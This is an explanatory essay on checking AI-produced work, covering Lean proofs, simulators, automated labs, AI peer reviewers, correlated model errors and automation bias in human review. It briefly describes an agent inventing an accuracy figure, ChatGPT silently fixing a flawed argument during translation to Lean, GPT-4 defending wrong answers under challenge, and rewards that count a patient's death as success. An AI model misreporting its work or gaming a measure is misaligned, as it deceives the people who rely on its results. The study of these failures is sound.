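Checking the report against the log still makes sense, because the log is a separate record of the run and an agent that only criticises its own report has no new evidence. But the log can be complete even when the work is bad. An agent that trained its model on the wrong data would still leave all the required files, and one that wrote an invented accuracy figure into the log might also pass the check.

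### How a proof checker works

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof, and a computer then checks every step. Here is a small example.

```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The top line is the statement that for every natural number n, there is a number k such that n + n = 2k, so doubling a number always gives an even one. The bottom line is the proof. It uses n as the value of k, then calls a built-in procedure named omega to show that n + n = 2 × n. Omega has to produce a detailed proof, which a small core program called the kernel checks against fixed rules. If someone replaces the n in the bottom line with n + 1, Lean rejects the proof because n + n does not equal 2 × (n + 1).

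A proof that the proof checker Lean accepts is equally sound whether it came from a famous mathematician or from a language model that failed a thousand times first. A reader still has to confirm that the author has not added extra assumptions or used the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a gap in the proof.

### Machine-checked results in 2026

The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) takes about n³ operations. By 2024 mathematicians had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and nobody had ruled out getting arbitrarily close to 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, produced by an unreleased model, that methods exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4. In November it published a proof that no method can do better. For very large matrices, doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the best methods and by 8 with the textbook one.

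Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean. In a separate audit, three proof checkers accepted the version for methods that do not use division. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives another proof that the exponent is at most 9/4 and has its own Lean version.

Formal proofs are especially useful when experts disagree. In September the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had claimed that the exponent is 2, which cannot be true if it is 9/4. Without a formal proof, referees might have spent months looking for the mistake in either long argument. Because Lean has accepted a proof of 9/4, the mistake must be in Sun's argument, provided that the formal statement means what it appears to mean.

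A paper that comes with a Lean proof may also contain many claims that Lean has never checked. OpenAI's paper gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for matrices of each size, but Kasanmascheff notes that OpenAI lists this bound as unformalised. Reports also differ about the formal version of the exponent result. Kasanmascheff writes that it allows division, while an earlier Russian report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), describes it as limited to methods without division.

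The same was true of the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others. Proof checkers catch sign errors, which tired readers can miss. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)).

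Formal checking used to be too slow for most research, but AI systems have made it much faster. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

Proof checkers can also test software, because what a program does with a given input is a mathematical question. A proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, whereas ordinary testing could try only some of those inputs. The proof would not cover larger inputs or rule out a fault in the chip that runs the program.

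### Whether the formal statement means what people intended

Without the 2, the statement in the Lean example becomes "there is a k such that n + n = k". Lean will accept a proof of this too, because k can be n + n. The new theorem looks much like the old one, but it no longer has anything to do with even numbers. A proof checker cannot detect this, because it has no access to what the author meant to prove.

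*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) collects several ways a formal version can differ from the original. One comes from default values. Suppose a textbook defines a number as the smallest one with a certain property, but no number has that property. Lean's function for finding the smallest natural number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean will accept theorems about a number that does not exist, much as the hospital's program reported a readmission rate for patients who were never in a trial.

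Such errors can spread through a whole project. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements from one book had been formalised, but one user could not find any formalised statement without a fatal error. Another found that in the algebraic geometry material, the system had proved only results already in Lean's main library. Meta had mostly used other AI models to check whether the translations were faithful.

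Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can faithfully translate every possible mathematical text. Deciding whether a definition refers to anything can be harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a question that no program can always answer. But the theorem only rules out a translator that never fails, even on contrived texts, and few people would expect a human translator to meet that standard either. Meta's textbooks are better evidence of how AI translation can fail in practice.

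Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because the two differ at x = 0. When they asked ChatGPT to translate the argument into Lean, it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

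Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step in the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change) of its input. The closest step in the Lean code needs five, so it proves something weaker. Another step differs in both the bound and the method of proving it. They conclude that the Lean code is no evidence that the written proof is right, but they do not say the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

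A reader who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version, but one who wants to reuse a step from the written paper would have to check that step separately. This is a kind of content failure, because the Lean proof exists and is sound but does not support every claim that people attach to it.

Proof checkers have greatly reduced how much people must read to trust a theorem, though they have not removed the need for human readers. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Bastounis and colleagues. The theorem takes one line, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A mathematician can check that line and the definitions it uses, and leave the rest to the proof checker, Lean. The Navier–Stokes problem needs a longer statement and more definitions, so there are more places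 where a mistake could occur.

A reader who checks only the statement may miss the proof's most interesting ideas. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed another result in OpenAI's matrix paper, one that researchers had sought since the early 1970s. It shows that the number of logic gates needed to detect duplicates in a list grows faster than the length of the list. OpenAI had not announced this result, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there noticed its significance before publication. Such cases are one reason mathematicians want rules requiring AI companies to explain their results.

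### Simulators and measured consequences

A proof shows what follows from definitions. To find out how a drug or a machine will behave, people often use a simulator, a program that imitates part of the world. A chess simulator can be complete because the rules fully define the game, and a program can become excellent by playing against itself. A simulator of a physical system depends on assumptions that can't be tested by running it.

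The simulated trials of the heart failure drug, for example, assume that it cuts readmissions from 30% to 20%. With 290 patients per arm, about 80% of the simulated trials detect the benefit. But if only 20% of this hospital's patients would be readmitted without the drug, and the drug still prevents a third of readmissions, the real trial would have only about a 58% chance of detecting the benefit. Simulating patients older than 80 would help even less, because they would respond to the drug however the programmer had assumed.

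David Silver and Richard Sutton, who research reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for results), want AI systems to learn much more from the world. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they criticise the usual practice of rewarding a model according to human prejudgement, where a person rates an answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. This gives the model little chance to discover ideas that the raters would fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton would base rewards on measured consequences instead. A health assistant, for example, could learn from changes in a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. People would still set the goals, and users' feedback would influence which measurements the system tried to improve.

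The essay is a proposal and reports no new experiment. One of its examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This shows how much a system can learn when its answers can be checked reliably and almost instantly. Such checks are rare in medicine, because a patient's improvement may take months to appear and can have many causes other than the treatment.

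Measurements can also reward the wrong thing. If a system earned rewards whenever heart failure patients stayed out of hospital, a patient who died at home would count as a success. Counting deaths together with readmissions would fix this, but somebody has to think of it in advance. The system therefore still depends on human judgement, but people use it to choose the measurement instead of rating each answer.

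### Automated laboratories

Machines that run experiments are older than language models. Ding and colleagues describe a machine called Adam, which in 2009 became the first to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Adam was part of a yeast genetics project that recorded hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form, so people could trace each claim back to its evidence.

Törnberg (2026) notes in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that agents built on language models now generate and test hypotheses in biology and operate scientific instruments. One of them, Robin (Ghareeb et al., *Nature*, 2026), searched the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Robin then proposed drugs that might do this, human scientists tested them on cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the results.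 An existing eye drug, ripasudil, increased the clearing of debris. The results are new evidence about what the drug does to those cells, but only a clinical trial could show whether it protects people's sight.

Physical results are valuable partly because a model's judgment of its own work is unreliable. Ding and colleagues mention ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

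But people and programs can misread instruments too. In 2023 the developers of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, reported that it had made dozens of new inorganic compounds. The laboratory identified its products by X-ray diffraction, which reveals how the atoms in a crystal are arranged from the pattern of X-rays they scatter. Other chemists re-examined the patterns and argued that the software had misinterpreted many of them, and that many of the supposedly new materials were already known. Everyone agreed that the robots had made something, but they disagreed about what the patterns meant. Experts settled on the likely errors by going back to the data. Tests of the TEA laser needed similar care, since a laser's failure to work did not prove that its design was wrong.

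Few research agents yet check their results against outside evidence as part of their working cycle. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that could run a full cycle of research and use the results to decide what to do next. Only one, which was older than language models, used a check from outside the system to validate its results within the cycle. Seven of the others mechanically re-ran their own procedures.

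Running a program, proof checker or experiment therefore adds observations of the world only in some cases. Calculations and proofs add none, and do not need to, because the questions they answer do not depend on how the world is. A simulator can reveal consequences that its makers did not foresee, but these still follow from their assumptions. An instrument gives an AI system new observations, as the thermometer did for the reviewers in the sealed room, and these can show that everything in the library is wrong. Research on AI is unusual because the program is itself the thing under study, so when an agent trains a model to see whether a method works, the run is a real experiment. That may be one reason automated research has advanced so quickly in computing, and it makes an accurate record of each run especially important.

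### The calculation and the trial

Before anyone reads the hospital's memo, a program should recompute the sample size. This takes about a second and should expose the error, as long as the program uses the 30% and 20% from the hospital's question. A person should check those inputs, which is much quicker than checking the calculation by hand.

No program can settle whether the drug works in patients over 80. An AI system could draft a trial plan, calculate how many patients the trial needs and write the analysis before the results arrive. The trial would need about 580 patients if the drug reduced readmissions from 30% to 20% in this group too, and about 2,500 if it reduced them only to 25%. Doctors would still have to recruit the patients and follow them for months.

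The trial could also give the wrong answer. If the hospital counted only patients who returned to its own wards, it would miss those who went elsewhere. If it enrolled 580 patients when it needed 2,500, it might well find no significant difference. A later memo could then cite that result as proof that the drug does not work in older patients.

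## Using AI models to review other AI models

Most sentences in the hospital's memo are not calculations, and nobody will run an experiment to test each one, but an AI model can read the whole memo within minutes. Developers have tried four ways of using models to review answers. A model can reread and revise its own answer. It can answer the same question many times so that a program can compare the answers. Several models can read and discuss one another's answers. A reviewer model can use tools to open the cited papers, run calculations and read code.

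Only an AI reviewer that uses its tools is sure to bring in information that no model generated. Review without tools can still catch mistakes that are easier to notice than to avoid, such as slips in algebra, but it works badly when the models are misinformed.

### Rereading an answer and repeating it

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to look for problems in their own answers to reasoning questions and then answer again. Accuracy fell because the models too often replaced right answers with wrong ones. Some earlier studies reported gains, but they told the model when its answer was wrong, which is an outside check.

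Developers have since trained models to check their steps as they work, so the GPT-4 results are a poor guide to how well current models catch reasoning errors. Missing facts are a different problem. In the October 2026 experiment by Singha Roy and colleagues, models that revised their own research reports showed clear improvement only when they received new evidence.

Repeating a question can show whether a model has a settled answer at all, since a model that is making something up will often make up something different the next time. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford built a measure on this idea, called semantic entropy, and published it in *Nature* in 2024. It works like this:

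1. Ask the model the same question several times, with the usual randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. "412 patients" and "The trial enrolled 412 people" go in one group.
3. Estimate the probability p of each group, most simply as its share of the answers, and calculate

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

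Suppose the hospital asks the model ten times how many patients a trial enrolled. Five answers mean 412, three mean 380 and two mean 450, which gives an entropy of about 1.5. If all ten mean 412, the entropy is 0, even if each is worded differently. A cruder measure that counted each wording as a separate answer would give 3.3, the same as for ten answers that contradicted one another. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into claims and had the model repeatedly answer questions about each claim.

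The method detects answers that vary, so it misses errors that a model repeats consistently. A model that has learned a false figure from its training text may give it ten times out of ten, with an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that they were not trying to catch such errors.

Two models can consistently give the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examines 46 difficult multiple-choice science questions that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models each answered repeatedly. On questions where GPT-4.1 and a Claude model settled on the same wrong option, the average agreement among a model's own answers was 84–93% for GPT-4.1 and 70–87% for Claude, depending on the pair of models. A program that checked only whether a model's answers varied would have passed many of these wrong answers as reliable.

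Measuring semantic entropy would therefore probably expose the memo's invented paper, because a model asked repeatedly who wrote the paper might well name different people. It would miss the undersized trial if the model had learned a rule of thumb that always gave 150 patients.

### Discussion among models

In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues at MIT and Google had several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. This "multi-agent debate" improved accuracy in arithmetic and in short biographies, but it also produced more answers than a single model would. Huang and colleagues later compared debate with a simple vote among the same number of separate answers to mathematics problems. The vote did better, so the extra answers seem to have helped more than the discussion.

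The Flaws-of-Others algorithm is a more elaborate form of debate but has not been tested. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) presents Skepthical, a newer system that reviews scientific papers and has been tested. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write separate reports without discussion, and GPT-5.1 merges them. Other parts of the system check the mathematics, the numbers and the citations.

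Skepthical, a multi-agent system, found 70.6% of the errors planted in a set of astrophysics papers. GPT-5.5 working alone, with a one-page list of what to look for, found 68.9%, so it is still unclear whether several agents detect errors better than one well-instructed model. But when the papers contained no planted errors, only 3% of Skepthical's objections were clearly wrong, compared with 17% of GPT-5.5's.

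### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Adding reviewers helps much less when they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose that three reviewers each miss a flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. But suppose that on 60% of cases they share one verdict, perhaps because they learned from the same text, and that they judge independently on the rest. All three then miss the flaw

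0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.027 ≈ 19%

of the time.

| Number of reviewers | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss it, if they share a verdict on 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 18% |

Adding reviewers cannot bring the miss rate in the last column below 18%, because the reviewers share a wrong verdict in 18% of cases. Making them share verdicts less often helps more. Three reviewers who shared a verdict on only 30% of cases would miss 11% of flaws, while a thousand who shared one on 60% would still miss about 18%.

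These figures assume that the editor acts on every objection, but false alarms add up too. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound claims, three independent reviewers will together object to 14% of them, and ten will object to 40%. Requiring two of the three to object would cut false alarms to under 1%, but the panel would then miss 22% of flaws even if its members were fully independent.

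### How often models make the same mistake

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote probably did worse partly because it gave weak and strong models equal weight, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap. Many human lawyers would also choose a tempting wrong option.

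However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote could not pick out the correct answer, but somebody who checked the statute book could have. Disagreement can be useful even when most of the sources are wrong, because it shows where to look. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how the chemist Sebastian Pios noticed that his AI model kept disagreeing with a standard reference database of boiling points. He assumed that the model was wrong, but when he checked the original papers, he found that the errors were in the database.

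The 87% figure covers only questions that models had already got wrong, so it doesn't show how often two models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this by taking the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and calculating the share in which both give the same wrong answer. If at least one model errs on 40 questions out of 100, and both give the same wrong answer to 10, the share is 25%. A hospital choosing a pair of AI reviewers would want this share to be low.

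A reviewing model may still make the same errors as the model it reviews, even if they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers an older generation of models, reports that one model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though they had no publicly known connection. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, so comparing two strong models' answers is less likely to expose the errors they still make.

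Reviews of scientific papers show a similar pattern. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites an analysis of 75,800 reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, in which Baumann and others concluded that AI reviewers agree with one another too much. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three AI reviewers together commented on the parts of a paper addressed by 83% of the human criticisms, but they made the same criticism in only 46% of cases. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI would leave a panel about as varied as before, but replacing all of them would lose about half of the humans' criticisms.

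How an AI reviewer works may matter more than which model family it uses. Zubeldia and colleagues measured how much six kinds of reviewer overlapped in the planted errors they caught, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than their detection rates would produce by chance and 1 means they caught exactly the same errors. The pairs scored between 0.2 and 0.54, but Skepthical and Claude Code, a programming agent, scored only about 0.04 on numerical errors and on citation errors, although both rely at least partly on Claude Opus 4.7. Skepthical found 80% of the numerical errors and Claude Code found 91%, so with that little overlap, the two together would have missed about one in 45. The test doesn't isolate the effect of mixing model families, because Skepthical differs from the other systems in several ways.

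### Twelve reviewers and 357 planted errors

Zubeldia and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison so far of plain models with reviewers that use tools. They took 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all posted after the models' training data ended. A program planted errors of four types: wrong numbers, faulty mathematics, misreported citations and general problems such as a conclusion that contradicts the abstract. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a changed sign in a minor term, to blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. Each altered copy contained four errors, and the reviewers also read a clean copy of every paper.

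The table covers the main systems. "Brief" means a one-sentence request for a referee report, and "detailed" means about 6,000 words of instructions. An objection to a clean copy counts as a false alarm if the judges found the objection clearly wrong. The table shows false alarms as a share of all objections to clean copies.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False alarms, astrophysics | False alarms, machine learning |
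|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, brief | 12% | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 37% | 51% | 6% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, brief | 37% | 44% | 1% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 53% | 72% | 5% | 12% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools), detailed | 61% | 73% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5, brief | 61% | 64% | 9% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 61% | 81% | 3% | 13% |
| Skepthical | 71% | 77% | 3% | 4% |

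The choice of model made the largest difference, followed by the instructions. Tools helped only if the reviewer used them. With the brief request, Claude Code only read the paper and replied, and it found fewer errors than the same model without tools. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran its own checking scripts, and in astrophysics it did better than the model without tools on both numbers and mathematics.

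Skepthical has to download the cited papers. Claude Code could also have downloaded them, but never did in the astrophysics runs. Skepthical found 47% of the misreported citations in astrophysics, and Claude Code found 27%. In machine learning, the plain models did as well as Skepthical (up to 58% against 53%), apparently because they had already learned the literature in training. Editors in fields less familiar to the models would do well to require the downloads. Even with them, Skepthical missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics, mainly because it never selected the relevant sentences for checking.

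Objections to the mathematics deserve the most suspicion. Judges found that 30% of those raised by the stronger systems were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections to general problems.

Some caution is warranted because Zubeldia and colleagues developed Skepthical, and AI models both planted the errors and judged which ones the reviewers had found. However, the team had finalized Skepthical's design before the astrophysics papers appeared, and one member checked the AI judges' decisions for one paper by hand and agreed with 127 of 132.

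An AI reviewer with tools can repeat a paper's experiments as well as read it. According to Qazinform, researchers at SAI Labs had AI agents rerun experiments from papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference. The agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34 of 92 papers with at least five testable claims. A failed rerun can mean that the paper is wrong, that its materials are incomplete or that the agent made a mistake, so a person still has to find out which.

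### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may be easier to find than the ones authors make by accident. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 papers whose authors had admitted a total of 91 errors, all serious enough for a correction or a retraction. The paper measured each model's recall, the share of the known errors it found, and its precision, the share of its objections that matched a known error.

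The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, so it raised about 15 other objections for each error it found. Repeated runs rarely found the same errors, and four runs together found 38% of them. o3 was much better at mathematics than at images. In four runs it found 63% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, did far worse overall but found 44% of the duplicated figures. Models from the same company can therefore complement each other as reviewers.

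In October 2026, Ruslan Rust's group reported giving 15 models the three trial papers from a 2008 *BMJ* experiment in which human reviewers had found 27% of the planted errors. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and the weakest model found more than half, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*. The models might have benefited from having seen old papers in training, but Opus found an even higher share, up to 99%, in 58 trials published in 2026.

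The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human reviewers. Nobody had told them to list every error, and Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that a language model, unlike a person, keeps looking after it finds a fatal flaw. The models could also draw on newer guidelines on how to run a trial. But these differences can hardly explain the gap between 27% and 96%, because the reviewers who recommended acceptance also missed many errors.

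The models have evidently improved at this task. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested how well earlier models could judge whether papers followed CONSORT, the standard guidelines for reporting randomised trials. The models could recognise items that a paper reported well, but could not reliably detect omissions or flaws in method. Omissions are hard to notice because the reviewer has to keep the whole paper in mind.

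AI reviewers also make the opposite mistake and say that something is missing when it is there. In Kim and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air quality paper for failing to correct a known bias, though the paper described its correction and gave the equation. The scientists judged 82–86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the highest-rated human reviewer. They also praised the AI reviewers for doing things that human reviewers seldom do. One expert was impressed that GPT-5.2 had opened the paper's code, and admitted that they don't regularly do this themselves because it takes too long.

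Kim and colleagues turned their ratings into an automatic test, PeerReview Bench, which measures precision and recall. Precision is the share of the AI's criticisms that are correct, significant and well supported, and recall is the share of the human reviewers' good criticisms that the AI also made. With up to five criticisms per paper, GPT-5.4 scored 94% on precision and 27% on recall, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% and 38%. Raising the limit to 15 increased GPT-5.4's recall to 42%, and its precision was 95%.

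A second human reviewer's report contained only about 26% of the first one's criticisms, so the AI's recall of 38% does not mean that it missed 62% of the paper's errors.

### Reviews that editors preferred

Other studies compare the quality of reviews rather than count errors. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues compared five models with human reviewers at the *BMJ*. An experienced editor rated each review on eight questions, each with a top score of 5. The models averaged 4.1 for identifying strengths and weaknesses and 4.0 for constructiveness, while the human reviewers averaged 2.7 and 3.0. These results are preliminary and come from 35 reviews of only five submissions. The team plans to extend the study to 200.

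Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University drew a stronger conclusion in October 2026. They compared 134 reviews from their service, which pays academics to review colleagues' drafts, with a Claude Opus model's reviews of the same papers. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that GPT-5.5, used as a judge, picked the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. King had expected to find a good case for human reviewing, and said the service would have to change course.

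The human reviewers here were paid and motivated, so tired volunteers can't explain the result. But if each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% is 26 judgements out of 30, a small sample for such a broad claim. The perfect score from GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence than it seems. Zubeldia and colleagues found that their AI judges did not favour reviewers from their own company, but the task was to decide whether a review had identified a particular error, which leaves little room for taste. They also noted that their check could not detect a preference for a certain prose style if all the judges shared it.

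In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave calls King and Worthington's paper provocative but overclaimed, and argues that it does not substantiate its headline results. He gave the paper to Claude Opus 5.5 with King and Worthington's own prompt, and it produced a critical report recommending major revision. He also describes a worry that the prompts given to AI reviewers could entrench whichever views dominate a discipline when the prompts are written. King and Worthington also warn that AI reviews could make science more uniform.

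### Why the results disagree

| Test | What counted as success | Result for AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT (Son and colleagues) | Finding errors that authors had admitted | 21% found, with 6% precision |
| PeerReview Bench (Kim and colleagues) | Making the good criticisms that human reviewers made | 14–39% made, with 53–94% precision |
| Twelve reviewers (Zubeldia and colleagues) | Finding planted errors in new papers | 71% and 81% found by the best system in each field |
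| Medical trials (Geekweek) | Finding planted errors of method | 96% found by the best model |
| *BMJ* submissions (Alahdab and colleagues) | A high rating from an editor | Above human reviewers on several questions |
| Harvard's paid reviews (Times Higher Education) | A judge's preference | Preferred in 87% of editors' judgements |

The disagreement is partly due to the models' release dates, since o3 came out in April 2025, well over a year before Opus 5.5. The errors also differ. Most of those in SPOT had survived publication, so human reviewers had probably missed them too, and many involved images. Errors in trial methods, by contrast, are the kind that medicine has checklists for.

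The tests also count false alarms differently. SPOT treats every objection not on its list as wrong, and Son and colleagues thought few of these extra objections were genuine discoveries. Zubeldia and colleagues counted an objection as a false alarm only if the judges found it clearly wrong. A reviewer that behaves the same way in both tests could therefore have a higher false-alarm rate on SPOT than in the later test.

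The largest difference, though, is between reviews that people rate highly and reviews that find errors. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free public service, has been tested on both. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) notes that the service's scores agree with a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers' scores agree with each other. Yet the service found only 41% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers. Human reviewers miss most errors, so an AI reviewer can agree with them and still miss most errors.

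Readers also reward qualities that have little to do with accuracy. In a small study of 38 review sessions, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that researchers preferred AI reviews that balanced criticism with constructive suggestions. AI reviewers have a similar weakness when they score papers. Baumann and others had a program rewrite 60 papers, mostly changing the style and adding no new experiments, and the AI reviewers' scores went up.

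The high ratings still have some value, because authors can act on a clear review more easily than on a muddled one. In a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted papers to ICML 2026, 35% said that a Google reviewing tool had identified errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said that its comments had led them to run more experiments, Qazinform reports. But ratings cannot replace a count of the errors found. One reviewer of the hospital's memo might praise its structure, suggest a clearer table and recommend a discussion of side effects. Another might write only that the trial needs 290 patients per arm and has 150. An editor could well rate the first review higher, even though the second identifies the flaw that would ruin the trial.

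## Using people to review AI answers

A doctor will probably read the hospital's memo before anyone acts on it, however many programs have checked it. This is human review in the strict sense, in which a person examines an individual answer and can correct or reject it before it has any effect. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, distinguishes it from three other kinds of human oversight. In an audit, someone checks answers after the fact, often only a sample. A policy sets rules in advance, such as forbidding staff to use a chatbot to choose doses. Monitoring tracks a system's overall performance over time.

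An audit can tell a hospital that its memos are unreliable without making any one of them safe. Suppose the memo contains 40 claims, including the four faulty ones, and an auditor checks ten at random. The chance that she finds at least one fault is

1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 70%

But on average she finds only one of the four errors in the memo. To remove them all, somebody has to check every claim, which makes human review the slowest and most expensive of the four methods.

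### What a person can add

A reviewer may have experience that helps her spot a doubtful claim. A geriatrician might question the claim about patients over 80 because many of her own patients have weak kidneys and take several other medicines. Gaining that experience takes years of training in the right specialty.

A person can also find out things that are not in any document. She can phone the researchers who ran the trial, look through the hospital's records or examine a patient. This may take days. A reviewer who reads only the memo and its sources adds no such information.

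Finally, a person can take responsibility for the memo by signing it. This improves the memo only if the signer has the time and knowledge to look for faults first.

### Automation bias

People often trust a machine's suggestion even when they have evidence against it. Researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, it can lead a clinician to follow bad advice despite contrary information, or to fail to act because the system gave no prompt. A doctor reviewing the memo could accept its figure of 150 patients per arm and fail to notice that it never mentions side effects.

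*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image was shown with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
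|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. They may also exaggerate the problem in practice, since people who used a product for months would presumably notice if it was wrong 30% of the time. But a product that was wrong only 1% of the time would give them much less reason to stay alert.

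Other experiments had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that incorrect AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI advice. It also says that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

A reviewer who asks a model to justify a doubtful answer can make matters worse. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied management consultants who used GPT-4 to solve a business problem. When some of the consultants checked its facts, pointed out inconsistencies or objected to its conclusions, GPT-4 often responded with more data and arguments for its original answer instead of correcting it. The study used a model from 2023, so it is a poor guide to how often current models do this. Even so, a reviewer who doubts an answer would do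 better to look for evidence outside the conversation.

### How citations affect reviewers

Citations should help with this problem, because they give the reviewer something to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 physicians working in dermatology. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer and its sources from CORA, a retrieval system built on the open model Llama-4 Scout. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

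Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When their answer differed from CORA's, their response depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

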